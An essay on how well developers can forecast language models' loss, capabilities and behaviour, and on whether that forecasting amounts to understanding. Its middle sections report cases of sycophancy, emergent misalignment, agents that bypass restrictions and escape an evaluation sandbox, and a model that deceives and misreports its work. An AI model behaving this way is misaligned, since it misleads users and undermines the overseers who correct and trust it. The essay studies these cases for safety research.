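A forecast of a benchmark score should be more accurate than a simple guess, such as no change or the average of earlier models' scores, because an error of 2 points is impressive only if scores on that benchmark change a lot. Two further conditions matter for claims about sudden jumps.

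A forecaster has to commit to a prediction before seeing the result, as OpenAI did with its coding forecast for GPT-4. Most of the researchers above only held back some models' results when fitting their curves, which is sensible but a weaker precaution if they already knew those results. Ruan and colleagues went further by publishing their equations in May 2024 and then testing them on 20 models that came out by the start of September, including Llama 3.1 405B. They report that the predictions remained accurate.

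The fit also has to leave out models that have already made the jump, or the forecaster is only describing a rise that has already been observed. Krajewski and colleagues' equation and OpenAI's coding forecast don't meet this requirement, because both need smaller models that already show some of the ability. Ruan and colleagues came closer by fitting their curves mostly to models that did poorly on the emergent tasks. But stronger models had already made those jumps by May 2024, so Ruan and colleagues knew that the jumps would occur and roughly what the curves should look like.

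A stricter test would start with a list of tasks that no existing model can do. For a stated training method, forecasters would publish the amount of compute at which they expect each ability to appear, then check their forecasts against later models. The list would have to include tasks that may never show a jump, because otherwise a method that predicts a jump for every task could look accurate while being useless. None of the forecasts in the table comes from a test like this.

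## Behaviour that surprised developers after training

Developers could forecast benchmark scores perfectly and still not know how a model will act once people use it. Pretraining loss is an even weaker guide, because reinforcement learning replaces next-token prediction with a different objective, such as giving correct answers or replies that users like. Two developers could start from the same base model, reward different things and end up with assistants that behave quite differently. Zhang and colleagues note that post-training can change performance substantially without more pretraining compute, so models with similar compute can perform very differently. People also use released systems in ways that no test set covers, which is the open-endedness that Ganguli and colleagues described.

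Pretraining loss still helps predict what a model can do after reinforcement learning. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), models with lower pretraining loss solved more problems on the first attempt after this training. The correlation was between −0.93 and −0.99, and was strongest when the models had received the most reinforcement learning. But a model that solves more problems may still flatter its users or go beyond its instructions.

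### Scaling curves for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has regular curves of its own. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted the share of problems a model solves, R, to the compute spent on this stage, C:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling it approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 2, close to the value for their recommended recipe, the model has made 80% of the gain at twice C_mid and 94% at four times C_mid.

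Khatri and colleagues fitted this curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, then continued the run to 100,000. The later scores closely followed the extrapolated curve. This is useful for deciding whether to continue an expensive run, but the forecast extended to only twice the compute used to fit the curve, compared with about 10,000 times for OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss. The forecast also relied on data from the same run, and they left prediction across model sizes to future work.

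The ceiling depends on the training recipe. For example, using higher numerical precision in the model's final layer raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The margin of error was about 0.02, estimated from three runs of a single recipe. Some recipes also became unstable in longer runs, so the regularity holds only for stable recipes.

Khatri and colleagues measured progress on 1,000 mathematics problems held out from the training data. The score on these problems is the counterpart of validation loss in pretraining, and they chose it because they thought scores on other benchmarks might be a poor basis for prediction. In runs with small batches, those scores stopped improving early even as the score on the held-out problems continued to rise.

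Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested whether such curves extend to other kinds of task. They trained one model on mathematics and another on mathematics and coding, fitted curves to the first 200 steps, and continued training to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. The forecasts were reliable for mathematics and for average scores, but less so for coding, planning and individual benchmarks. They also compared the levelling-off curve with one that rises steadily with the logarithm of compute. The two were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps, so a forecaster could not have chosen between them from the fit alone. Afterwards, the mathematics-only model stayed closer to the steady rise, while the model trained on both levelled off.

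Effects on tasks outside the training subject were harder to anticipate. Cheng and colleagues gave a Qwen model and a Gemma model the same mathematics training, and on many other tasks one model improved while the other got worse.

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) tested its forecasts in Craftax, a game environment, at ten to a hundred times the compute of the fitted runs. The fitted laws were accurate, but the best performance for each amount of compute did not follow a single straight line on logarithmic axes throughout training. The paper therefore argues against expecting scaling laws in arbitrary reinforcement-learning environments.

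Each of these curves tracks success at a task the researchers chose to score. If the reward leaves out honesty, for example, the score could rise exactly as forecast while the model becomes less honest.

### The over-agreeable GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company expected a fairly subtle change, but the model became noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

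OpenAI's tests before release had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to go ahead. It completed the release on a Friday, saw from early use over the weekend that something was wrong, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

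OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. Its early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The trial with users relied partly on similar ratings, so it was probably a poor test for sycophancy.

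GPT-4o's sycophancy surprised OpenAI, but that is weak evidence that nobody could have predicted it. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and a suitable test might have revealed the problem before release. The company has since said that it will add such tests and treat similar problems as reasons to block a launch.

### Emergent misalignment

A result from Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit research organisation, also surprised experts. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on 6,000 examples of computer code with undisclosed security flaws. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code. But it also said that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazis and gave dangerous advice in reply to harmless questions. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. "Emergent" here means that nobody had trained the model to behave this way,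 not that the behaviour appears above a certain model size.

The researchers discovered the problem by accident, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). They were studying whether models can describe their own behaviour, and when they asked this model to rate its alignment, it gave itself 40 out of 100. They then asked it for a napalm recipe, which it refused to give, and found the problem only when they moved on to innocuous questions. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did.

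Before publishing, Betley and colleagues described possible results to AI safety researchers who had not seen the real ones and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the actual results as highly surprising, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*. This is better evidence than a developer's recollection, because people often believe afterwards that they had expected a result. But rating surprise is different from trying to forecast a result with data from earlier fine-tuning experiments.

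Control experiments narrowed down the cause. The Decoder reports that models showed no misalignment when trained on the same prompts with secure code, or on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. Models trained on only 500 different examples showed little misalignment.

The evidence on scale is less clear. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which Quanta Magazine describes as smaller than GPT-4o, gave misaligned answers less often, and GPT-4o mini gave none unless the researchers asked for code. Owain Evans, who leads Truthful AI, said this suggested that larger models might be more vulnerable. But the three models may differ in much more than size, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of size.

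Once researchers knew about emergent misalignment, they could reproduce and partly explain it. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) measured misalignment rates of 27%, 35% and 27% in models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) compared models' internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found a feature, associated with a toxic persona, that could be used to predict whether a model would be misaligned. Fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples restored its normal behaviour.

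In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) strengthened or weakened individual features in four open models. This produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in normal models and brought misaligned ones back to nearly normal. When they searched a million web documents for text linked to these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. On this account, the models learned the basis for the behaviour during pretraining, but it was not visible in the loss curve.

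However, a misalignment rate of around 5% is weak evidence that malicious training data in particular caused the misalignment, because training on harmless data has produced similar rates. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for stronger evidence in this field, describes models fine-tuned on unusual but harmless preferences. An automated judge classified 5.9% of coherent answers as misaligned after training on aesthetic preferences, and 4.5% after training on scatological ones. An earlier study had found 4.0% after training on misaligned code.

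### Unauthorised actions by agents

By 2026, OpenAI was building agents that could work on a task for hours or days without supervision. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes one that the company's staff used internally. Earlier models had usually stopped when they met a technical restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes found a way around it. OpenAI's existing tests had not captured this behaviour. Staff noticed it by monitoring a limited deployment, and the company paused access.

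Some of the trouble came from the set-up. In one case, OpenAI had told the agent to share its results only inside the company, but the benchmark's instructions were to post them publicly, and the agent followed those. The conflict helps explain the agent's goal, but it doesn't excuse bypassing a restriction to reach it. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and that training them to remember better helped.

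OpenAI used the failures to write new tests, so that the next deployment could be tested for the same types of failure. It also built a monitor that reviews an agent's whole sequence of actions. OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations and found that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. It judged the ones they missed to be low severity.

In a more serious incident that summer, OpenAI agents left the isolated environment of a cybersecurity evaluation and gained access to systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They did so while trying to complete their assignment, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. The agents' choice of method and their weak isolation both contributed to the harm, which better isolation could have prevented without changing the model. OpenAI paused some frontier training for two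 weeks to strengthen isolation and monitoring, and held back certain larger reinforcement-learning runs for longer.

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, so it presumably expected the model to meet its standards. In internal tests before release, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done, as described in Rai's news report *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026). It also went beyond the tasks testers had authorised and did not check with them first.

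The new model was also more likely to finish a task. According to Digital Trends, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to make an agent persist through obstacles while staying within its permitted scope. A benchmark that scores only completed tasks could count the same persistence as progress.

OpenAI intends to use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 and to correct the deceptive behaviour with further reinforcement learning, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. This suggests the company doesn't regard pretraining as the source of the problem, although it had not yet investigated the root cause. The news reports give no rates of deception, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short.

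### What case reports can establish

The GPT-4o update shows that a developer's tests can miss a serious problem before release. Such cases can't show how often models surprise their developers, because companies have little reason to publish a report when a model behaves as expected. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year. To estimate a rate of surprises, one would need to know what the company expected of each update and what happened.

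Developers may be surprised by a behaviour because it was impossible to forecast, or only because nobody tried. Betley and colleagues' survey is unusual because it recorded what other experts thought before they knew the outcome. OpenAI published no comparable prediction for sycophancy or for its agents' behaviour.

These cases are even weaker evidence about scale, because none of the reports compares models that differ only in size. OpenAI blamed the GPT-4o problem on a combination of rewards, and faulty isolation or conflicting instructions contributed to the agent incidents. To find out whether scale itself makes behaviour less predictable, researchers would have to give models of several sizes the same post-training and test them in the same environment. The evidence for inverse scaling comes from comparisons closer to this, but they mostly used short test questions.

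### Forecasting rare behaviours

Developers can forecast some behaviour, at least for a model that already exists. A developer may test a model on a thousand queries and see no harmful answers, then release it to users who send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the smaller sample to estimate what will happen at the larger scale.

Their method uses the probability, p, that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour, which can be measurable even when the model nearly always refuses. They find that as the number of queries, n, grows, −log p for the query with the highest p falls roughly as a power of n. They fit this trend to the ten highest values of p in the test sample and extend it to larger samples.

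Suppose the worst query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. If p is the chance of a harmful answer, −log₁₀ p has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by a third again each time the number of queries grows tenfold, it will be 2.67 for the worst query in 10,000 and 1.78 for the worst in 100,000, which are chances of about 1 in 460 and 1 in 60. A developer who had seen only refusals would have good reason to expect a harmful answer after release.

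Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Forecasts this imprecise are still useful for deciding whether a risk is negligible. Over a broader range of sample sizes, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from typical queries.

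They also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose a misaligned action, such as seeking power or avoiding being shut down, under different system prompts (a developer's standing instructions). The average error in the highest probability was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. On questions where no prompt in the test sample had made the misaligned choice more likely than not, the errors were 14 and 18 points. The questions were all multiple-choice, and a model may behave differently in open-ended work.

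Jones and colleagues simulated deployments at most a thousand times the size of the test sample. The developer must also name the behaviour beforehand, so the method would not have alerted OpenAI to sycophancy while the company had no test for it. The developer must also assume that the test queries resemble the ones the model will receive later. That may be reasonable for a chatbot whose developer has records of past conversations, but it is much less safe for a new kind of agent, because queries from short tasks may be very different from the situations the agent reaches after hours of working alone.

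## The argument that predictable loss shows models are understood

Developers can forecast training loss more accurately than capabilities or behaviour. This may seem to show that they understand the models, and three different claims could support that conclusion. The first is that training has become predictable engineering. The second is that a few large-scale variables govern the outcome, as they do in much of physics. The third and most ambitious is that regularities such as scaling laws show that researchers will be able to find a scientific theory of deep learning.

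### Who makes each claim

In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026), who works at Google DeepMind, comes close to the engineering claim, pointing out that scaling laws hold over many orders of magnitude and let researchers predict the final loss before they commit to a large training run. But Nguyen doesn't treat this predictability as understanding. Nguyen considers good explanations a separate and more uncertain matter, and says developers make up for weak theory with testing, monitoring and benchmarks.

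Simon and colleagues make the other two claims in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They write that, within a family of architectures, the final loss is "governed by only three scalar variables": compute, dataset size and network size. Any two of these roughly fix the third. They also think the loss is so predictable that it probably has a simple explanation, which nobody has found yet.

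Neither paper claims that researchers already understand language models well. Simon and colleagues call current understanding "primitive" because developers still discover training methods largely by trial and error. They think the mysteries may be deeper now than ten or twenty years ago.

### The case for a theory

Simon and colleagues expect a theory they call "learning mechanics". It would describe, mostly in terms of averages, how training changes a network, much as mechanics in physics describes how forces move objects. They give five lines of evidence that such a theory is emerging.

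Researchers can calculate exactly how some simplified networks learn. If they remove the nonlinear steps from a network, each layer only multiplies its input by a table of numbers, but the network still trains in a complicated way. The calculations show that it learns the strongest patterns in its data first and weaker ones later. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simple functions before complex ones.

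Other networks become easier to analyse when researchers treat them as infinitely wide, because researchers can then track the units as a population instead of individually. The result depends on how the final layer's weights are scaled down as the width grows. If the weights shrink in proportion to 1/√width, the network's internal features hardly change during training, but if they shrink in proportion to 1/width, the network learns new features, as real networks do.

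Another of the five lines of evidence is a practical use of this analysis, which shows how to adjust settings such as the learning rate as a network gets wider. With the right adjustment, the best learning rate stays almost constant, so developers can tune a small model and reuse the setting in a large one.

Different networks are also alike in some ways. Image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. Networks with different designs or training data often develop similar internal representations, although the degree of similarity depends on how researchers measure it.

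The remaining evidence consists of simple empirical laws. Scaling laws are the best known, but a law about curvature is a better example of a regularity that researchers can partly explain. Suppose that the loss near a minimum rises as λx²/2, where x is a parameter's distance from its best value and λ is the curvature. The gradient is λx, so a training step with learning rate η changes x to

x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x

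The distance shrinks if the curvature λ is below 2/η, which is 200 for a learning rate η of 0.01. Above that limit, every step overshoots by more than the last. When researchers trained networks on all their data at every step, the highest curvature typically rose until it was close to 2/η and then stayed there. The formula explains why the rise stops at that value, and later work showed how the oscillations push the network back towards flatter regions. Nobody has fully explained why the curvature rises.

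Simon and colleagues compare such laws with those of Kepler and Boyle, which scientists found in data before anyone could derive them. The comparison is a reasonable ground for optimism, but a list of famous laws leaves out the regularities that led nowhere. A formula can predict new data correctly and still be a coincidence. The Titius–Bode law, an 18th-century formula for the planets' distances from the Sun, fitted the six planets then known and predicted the distance of Uranus, discovered in 1781, to within about 2%. But it put Neptune almost 30% too far out, and it still has no accepted explanation.

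Scaling laws are very unlikely to be a coincidence, because the evidence comes from many architectures and datasets. They seem more likely to have an explanation that is too general to reveal much about any particular model. Nguyen mentions the central limit theorem, which explains why the normal distribution appears so often in sampled data. The theorem helps explain why adult heights roughly follow a bell curve, but it doesn't identify the genes involved. Simon and colleagues argue that behaviour common to many networks should depend on the features those networks share. If so, a theory of that behaviour would leave out whatever distinguishes two models with the same loss.

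Simon and colleagues also respond to people who think decades of work should have produced a theory by now. They reply that recent models have given researchers much more to measure, that the field has grown, and that other sciences also took decades. They accept that a theory of large language models will take a long time, but think theories of smaller parts, such as the rule for adjusting the learning rate, are already useful. They tell critics who think only a model's high-level behaviour matters that deep learning needs its own physics, biology and psychology. They put learning mechanics at the level of physics, the furthest of the three from questions about a model's capabilities, personality and goals.

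### What an explanation has to do

The best philosophical support for the argument from predictable loss comes from *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948). In their account, we explain an event by deducing it from general laws and the particular conditions. A prediction has the same logical form and differs only in being made before the event. So if scaling laws count as general laws, someone who can deduce a model's loss from its size and amount of training text has explained that loss. In *Two Models of Scientific Explanation*, Hempel accepts that even Kepler's laws explain some aspects of planetary motion.

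However, Hempel and Oppenheim require laws to be true and to hold without exception, whereas a fitted scaling law is a trend that holds for a particular training recipe. Even if a scaling law explains one model's loss, it doesn't explain why loss follows that law. On their account, explaining a law requires deducing it from a more comprehensive one, as when physicists derive Kepler's laws from Newton's.

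Hempel and Oppenheim held that a law is explained by deducing it from a more comprehensive one, but they admitted that they couldn't define "more comprehensive". Someone could combine Kepler's laws and Boyle's law into one statement and then deduce Kepler's laws from it, but this would explain nothing. Theories that derive one power law from another raise a similar concern. The quantization model, for example, derives the power law for loss from an assumed power law in how often skills are needed. It would be a much better explanation if someone could measure those frequencies independently.

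We can also deduce a cause from its effect without explaining the cause. We can deduce a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the Sun, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. Similarly, anyone who knows a model's loss and how much text it was trained on can solve the Chinchilla equation for the number of parameters, but the loss isn't the reason the model has that many.

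The philosopher James Woodward avoids this problem by saying that a good explanation lets us work out what would happen if someone intervened to change the conditions. A taller pole would cast a longer shadow, but if we made the shadow longer by waiting until evening, the pole would stay the same height. Nguyen similarly values explanations because they support counterfactual reasoning.

de Regt, in *Kelvin’s dictum revived*, puts more weight on what scientists can do with a theory, and argues that understanding lies in the ability to use it to generate predictions. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Understanding Scientific Understanding* quotes one of de Regt's criteria, by which a theory is intelligible if scientists can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. Scaling laws do well by this standard. A developer can see without calculating that a huge model trained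 on very little text will waste compute, or that each further improvement will cost more than the last.

For scientists to understand a phenomenon, de Regt also requires an explanation that is based on an intelligible theory, fits the evidence and is consistent. The reviewer objects that a just-so story could meet these conditions. The objection matters for scaling laws because the manifold, superposition and quantization accounts are all easy to reason with and can produce the same curve. A feeling of understanding isn't enough to choose between them. *Understanding Physics* (2021) describes J. D. Trout's argument that scientists have often felt they understood something when their explanation was wrong.

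### Four tests, and the example of the gas law

These accounts suggest four tests of how well researchers understand a regularity:

- Can they extend it to new cases?
- Can they work out what a change of materials or design would do?
- Can they derive its constants?
- Can they tell in advance where it will fail?

Boyle's law is a useful comparison because physicists could answer more of these questions once they had the kinetic theory of gases. Under the law, the pressure of a fixed amount of gas at constant temperature is proportional to 1/volume, a power law with an exponent of −1. People could use it without knowing what a gas consists of. Tel Aviv University's *Kinetic Molecular Theory Basic Postulates* describes the later ideal-gas equation, which includes Boyle's law, as an empirical relation that doesn't explain why it holds. Even a simple program can find laws of this kind. *The Past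 and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes BACON, an early program that rediscovered the forms of well-known laws by searching numerical data for ratios, products and differences that stayed constant.

In the kinetic theory, which Rudolf Clausius published in a complete form in 1857, pressure comes from molecules hitting the walls of the container. Suppose a cube with sides of length s contains N molecules of mass m. A molecule that hits a wall at speed u bounces back, which changes its momentum by 2mu, and returns to the same wall after a time of 2s/u. Its average force on the wall is therefore mu²/s. Adding up the forces from all the molecules and dividing by the wall's area, s², gives the pressure, P. Molecules move equally in all three directions on average, so the average of u² is one third of c², the average squared speed. Since the volume, V, is s³,

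PV = (1/3)Nmc²

Mendoza (1961) points out in *A sketch for a history of the kinetic theory of gases* that this requires only the assumption that the molecules' impacts produce the pressure. At constant temperature, the average kinetic energy of the molecules is also constant, so the right-hand side is fixed and the exponent has to be −1.

With this theory, physicists can also answer questions that Boyle's law doesn't cover. A methane molecule is four times as heavy as a helium atom, so at the same temperature it typically moves half as fast, and at equal pressure methane leaks through a pinhole at half the rate. The theory also shows where the law should fail. The ideal gas law assumes point particles with no forces between them (Oxford Philosophical Society, 2025), so it should become inaccurate when a gas is so dense or cold that the size of the molecules and the attraction between them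 matter.

Newton did something similar for Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's orbital period, T, to its distance from the Sun, r. For a circular orbit, the acceleration due to gravity, GM/r², must equal the acceleration that keeps the planet on its circle, 4π²r/T². This gives

T² = 4π²r³/(GM)

The period therefore grows as distance to the power 3/2, an exponent that follows from gravity weakening with the square of distance. The constant depends on M, the mass of the Sun, so a planet at the same distance from a star four times as massive would have half the period. Without Newton's theory, astronomers had to measure the constant separately for the Sun's planets and for Jupiter's moons. Developers similarly have to fit the loss equation again when they change their training data.

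| Test | Boyle's law alone | Boyle's law with kinetic theory | Scaling laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the curve | Reliable in the range people have tested | Reliable within limits that the theory predicts | Often reliable over large increases in compute, for one recipe |
| Predict the effect of a change | Changes in pressure or volume | Also changes in the molecules | Changes in model size or amount of text, but not in the kind of text or architecture |
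| Derive the exponent | No, people had to measure it | Yes | Not reliably, though there is some recent progress |
| Predict where the law fails | No, people had to find out by experiment | Yes | Mostly by experiment |

Scaling laws are strongest at extrapolation, as OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss showed. Nguyen counts them among the few frameworks in deep learning that can extrapolate far. Most other predictions in the field apply only to closely related settings, unlike the theory of gravity, which explains both falling objects on Earth and the Moon's orbit.

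Scaling laws can predict the effects of some interventions but not others. Developers choose a model's size and its amount of training text, so they have direct experimental evidence of what changing either one does. This gives scaling laws an advantage over Kepler's laws, because Kepler could only observe the planets. But the usual equation has no variable for the kind of text or for the architecture, so developers can't use it to calculate the effect of changing those.

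Researchers still can't reliably derive the exponents. Simon and colleagues call deriving them a decisive test for any theory of scaling laws, and they expect that learning mechanics can pass it in the next decade. The 2/η limit on curvature is encouraging because researchers first found it by experiment and later derived it.

Developers know some of the conditions under which scaling laws fail, such as training on far too little text for a model's size, but they learned this mostly from experiments. Simon and colleagues describe a better kind of knowledge in fluid mechanics. Engineers calculate the Reynolds number from a pipe's diameter and the fluid's speed, density and viscosity. They use it to predict whether the flow will be smooth or turbulent, even when they can't calculate the turbulent flow itself. Developers have no comparable way to tell from the loss equation that a trend is about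 to break. Simon and colleagues want the limits of learning mechanics to be as explicit as those in fluid mechanics, and expect the theory to fail for many small or specially constructed networks.

### Understanding averages

A supporter of the argument could reply that these tests demand too much, because no science predicts every detail. An engineer can understand a boiler without tracking its molecules. Simon and colleagues compare a theory that covers everything in a network to a map as large as the world, which would be of little use. They want a theory that trades detail for insight.

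Some philosophers would also say that a law can provide understanding before anyone explains it. *Understanding Physics* argues that scientific understanding includes answering "what" questions as well as "why" questions. In *Experiments and Phenomenological Laws in Scientific Understanding*, Zhao and Wang argue, against de Regt, that experiments and laws that describe phenomena can give explanatory understanding without a theory.

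Standards of understanding have also changed before. Lord Kelvin judged whether physicists understood a subject by whether they could make a mechanical model of it, but de Regt explains that quantum theory made this impossible in general. In *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, de Regt and Dieks (2003) conclude that whether a theory counts as intelligible depends on the context and can change over time. Nguyen raises a similar possibility for AI, since what a neural network computes may have no short description that people could follow.

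This is a good reply for the loss itself. Hoffmann and colleagues built Chinchilla based on their fitted curves, and it would be strange to say they understood nothing about training just because they couldn't derive the exponents.

The reply gives much weaker support to the claim that researchers understand the models, because averages leave out more that matters in a language model than in a gas. A litre of air at room temperature contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and chance variations in their total kinetic energy come to less than one part in 100 billion. Whether a boiler bursts depends on the pressure, not on any individual molecule. But two language models with the same average loss can differ in abilities and behaviour that matter to users, and these differences don't average out in a larger model as chance variations among molecules do in a larger volume of gas.

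## The argument that unpredictable capabilities show models are not understood

People who doubt that anyone understands language models often start from the same contrast between predictable loss and surprising capabilities. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers can forecast a new model's average loss, but not which capabilities it will have.
2. If developers understood the model, they could forecast its capabilities.
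3. So they don't understand it.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The first premise needs some qualification, because researchers have forecast several benchmark scores to within a few points. They have had much less success forecasting abilities that smaller models don't show at all.

The second premise is a claim about what understanding involves, so no experiment can settle it. Hempel and Oppenheim's account supports it, because they held that an explanation of an event could also have served as a prediction. The philosopher Michael Scriven objected with a medical example. Only people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, a brain disease, but most of them never do. Doctors can therefore explain a case of paresis that they could not have predicted.

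### Emergence and ignorance of mechanisms

Authors who say that models are poorly understood give two different reasons. One is that abilities appear without warning as models grow, which is called emergence. The other is that nobody can say in detail how a trained model produces its answers.

Prediction and understanding don't require each other. For about 70 years, doctors could predict that aspirin would relieve pain without knowing how it works. The Game of Life, a simple computer simulation, is the opposite case. A live square on a grid survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead square comes alive if exactly three are. Those rules are the whole mechanism, but people learned by running the simulation that one pattern of five live squares keeps changing for 1,103 steps before it settles down.

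Ganguli and colleagues base their argument on emergence and on the open-endedness of models' inputs and outputs. They point out that a company can estimate the cost of training precisely, and can also estimate the return if something it sells improves smoothly as loss falls. A search company doesn't need to know which queries a model will improve, as long as results get better on average. People responsible for safety can't rely on averages, because one harmful ability may matter more than thousands of harmless ones, and that ability may be absent from every smaller model they test.

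*Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) uses both grounds but presents them as separate claims. On emergence, it compares training a larger model to "buying a mystery box", since the developer can expect valuable new abilities without knowing which ones. Researchers apparently discovered GPT-3's ability to learn practical tasks from a few examples only after training it. Several months after its wide release, they discovered that it could solve problems better by writing out its reasoning. These are good examples of surprise, but they don't show that a forecast would have failed, because people may not have looked for the abilities.

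Bowman supports his claim that experts can't interpret models by pointing to the hundreds of billions of connections in a large model, and to methods that seemed to explain models' behaviour but later proved misleading. This evidence would be just as strong if every benchmark score rose steadily, without jumps.

Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, also use both grounds. They describe emergent behaviour as the main sign that language models are complex systems, and conclude that tests alone may not be enough to make them safe. They also argue that because researchers don't know how models learn from examples in a prompt, it is hard to predict how a prompt might change a model's behaviour or get around its safeguards.

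In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says developers can't meaningfully predict harmful behaviour because they don't understand what happens inside the models. He quotes his colleague Chris Olah's remark that AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Amodei's reasoning mostly reverses the argument above, which infers a lack of understanding from failed predictions. Supporting each claim only with the other would be circular.

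Amodei also has separate evidence that models are not understood. Anthropic's researchers found over 30 million features, or internal patterns that correspond to concepts, in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. They believe that even a small model may contain a billion or more, in which case they had found about 3% at most. But Amodei's claim that this lack of understanding is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology" seems too strong, since aspirin was used for decades before anyone knew how it worked.

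Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) take a similar position in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' internal workings. They write that people specify how models learn, but not what they learn. They use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what researchers know about how they do it.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence, for governments, with guidance from over 100 experts. According to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, they say even developers often find it hard to predict how and why models acquire new capabilities. The summary in heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* lists unpredictable capabilities and insufficient research into how models function as separate obstacles to managing risk, so Bengio, Clare and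 colleagues also seem to use both grounds.

The agreement among these works is weaker evidence because the groups behind them are connected. Amodei is one of Ganguli's co-authors, and Bengio advised on both Anwar and colleagues' agenda and Barez and colleagues' survey.

### Dice and weather

The second premise is false as it stands, because people understand many systems that they can't predict in detail. Nobody can reliably predict a single roll of a fair die, but the average of 1,000 rolls will fall between 3.39 and 3.61 about 95% of the time. We still understand dice, because we know the probability of each number and we know that tiny differences in the throw make single rolls hard to predict.

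Weather is a more useful comparison because it involves a complicated process and not just chance. Suppose that errors in a temperature forecast double every two days. An error of 0.1 degrees in today's measurements would grow to 3.2 degrees after ten days. Halving the initial error would extend the useful forecast by only two days, because the error would then reach 3.2 degrees after twelve days. A meteorologist who can work this out understands something important about the weather even when the forecast is wrong.

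Ganguli and colleagues' comparison of language models with the weather does not support the argument, because a system can have predictable averages and surprising details even when people understand it well. Amodei acknowledges the general point in a footnote, where he lists economies, snowflakes and human evolution among the systems that people understand in principle but not in detail.

Understanding a network completely might not be enough to predict what it will do in use. Anwar and colleagues cite a proof that a fairly small transformer with specially chosen weights could approximate any continuous function, given the right prompt. Whoever chose the weights could know exactly how the network works and still be surprised by what users get it to do. But the prompts in the proof are unrealistically long, and nobody knows whether ordinary training produces such weights.

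### Whether capabilities are like the weather

A defender of the argument can repair the second premise by saying that if developers understood a model, they could either forecast its capabilities or explain why their forecasts fail and how large the errors are likely to be. Meteorologists meet this condition. They know the equations for how air moves and exchanges heat, and how errors grow. They run the same forecast many times from slightly different starting conditions. If it rains in 70 runs out of 100, they can forecast a 70% chance of rain and later check how often such forecasts come true.

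Developers also know the relevant equations, in a sense, because they wrote the training program. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* describes modern AI as "creation without understanding", but calls the phrase somewhat exaggerated, because each artificial neuron performs simple arithmetic that researchers know exactly. Weather equations describe what people want to forecast, such as temperature, pressure and wind, whereas training equations describe billions of weights, and nobody has a general formula for working out from the weights whether a model can do long division. A computer can also simulate tomorrow's weather in advance, but calculating a large model's weights exactly would mean training it.

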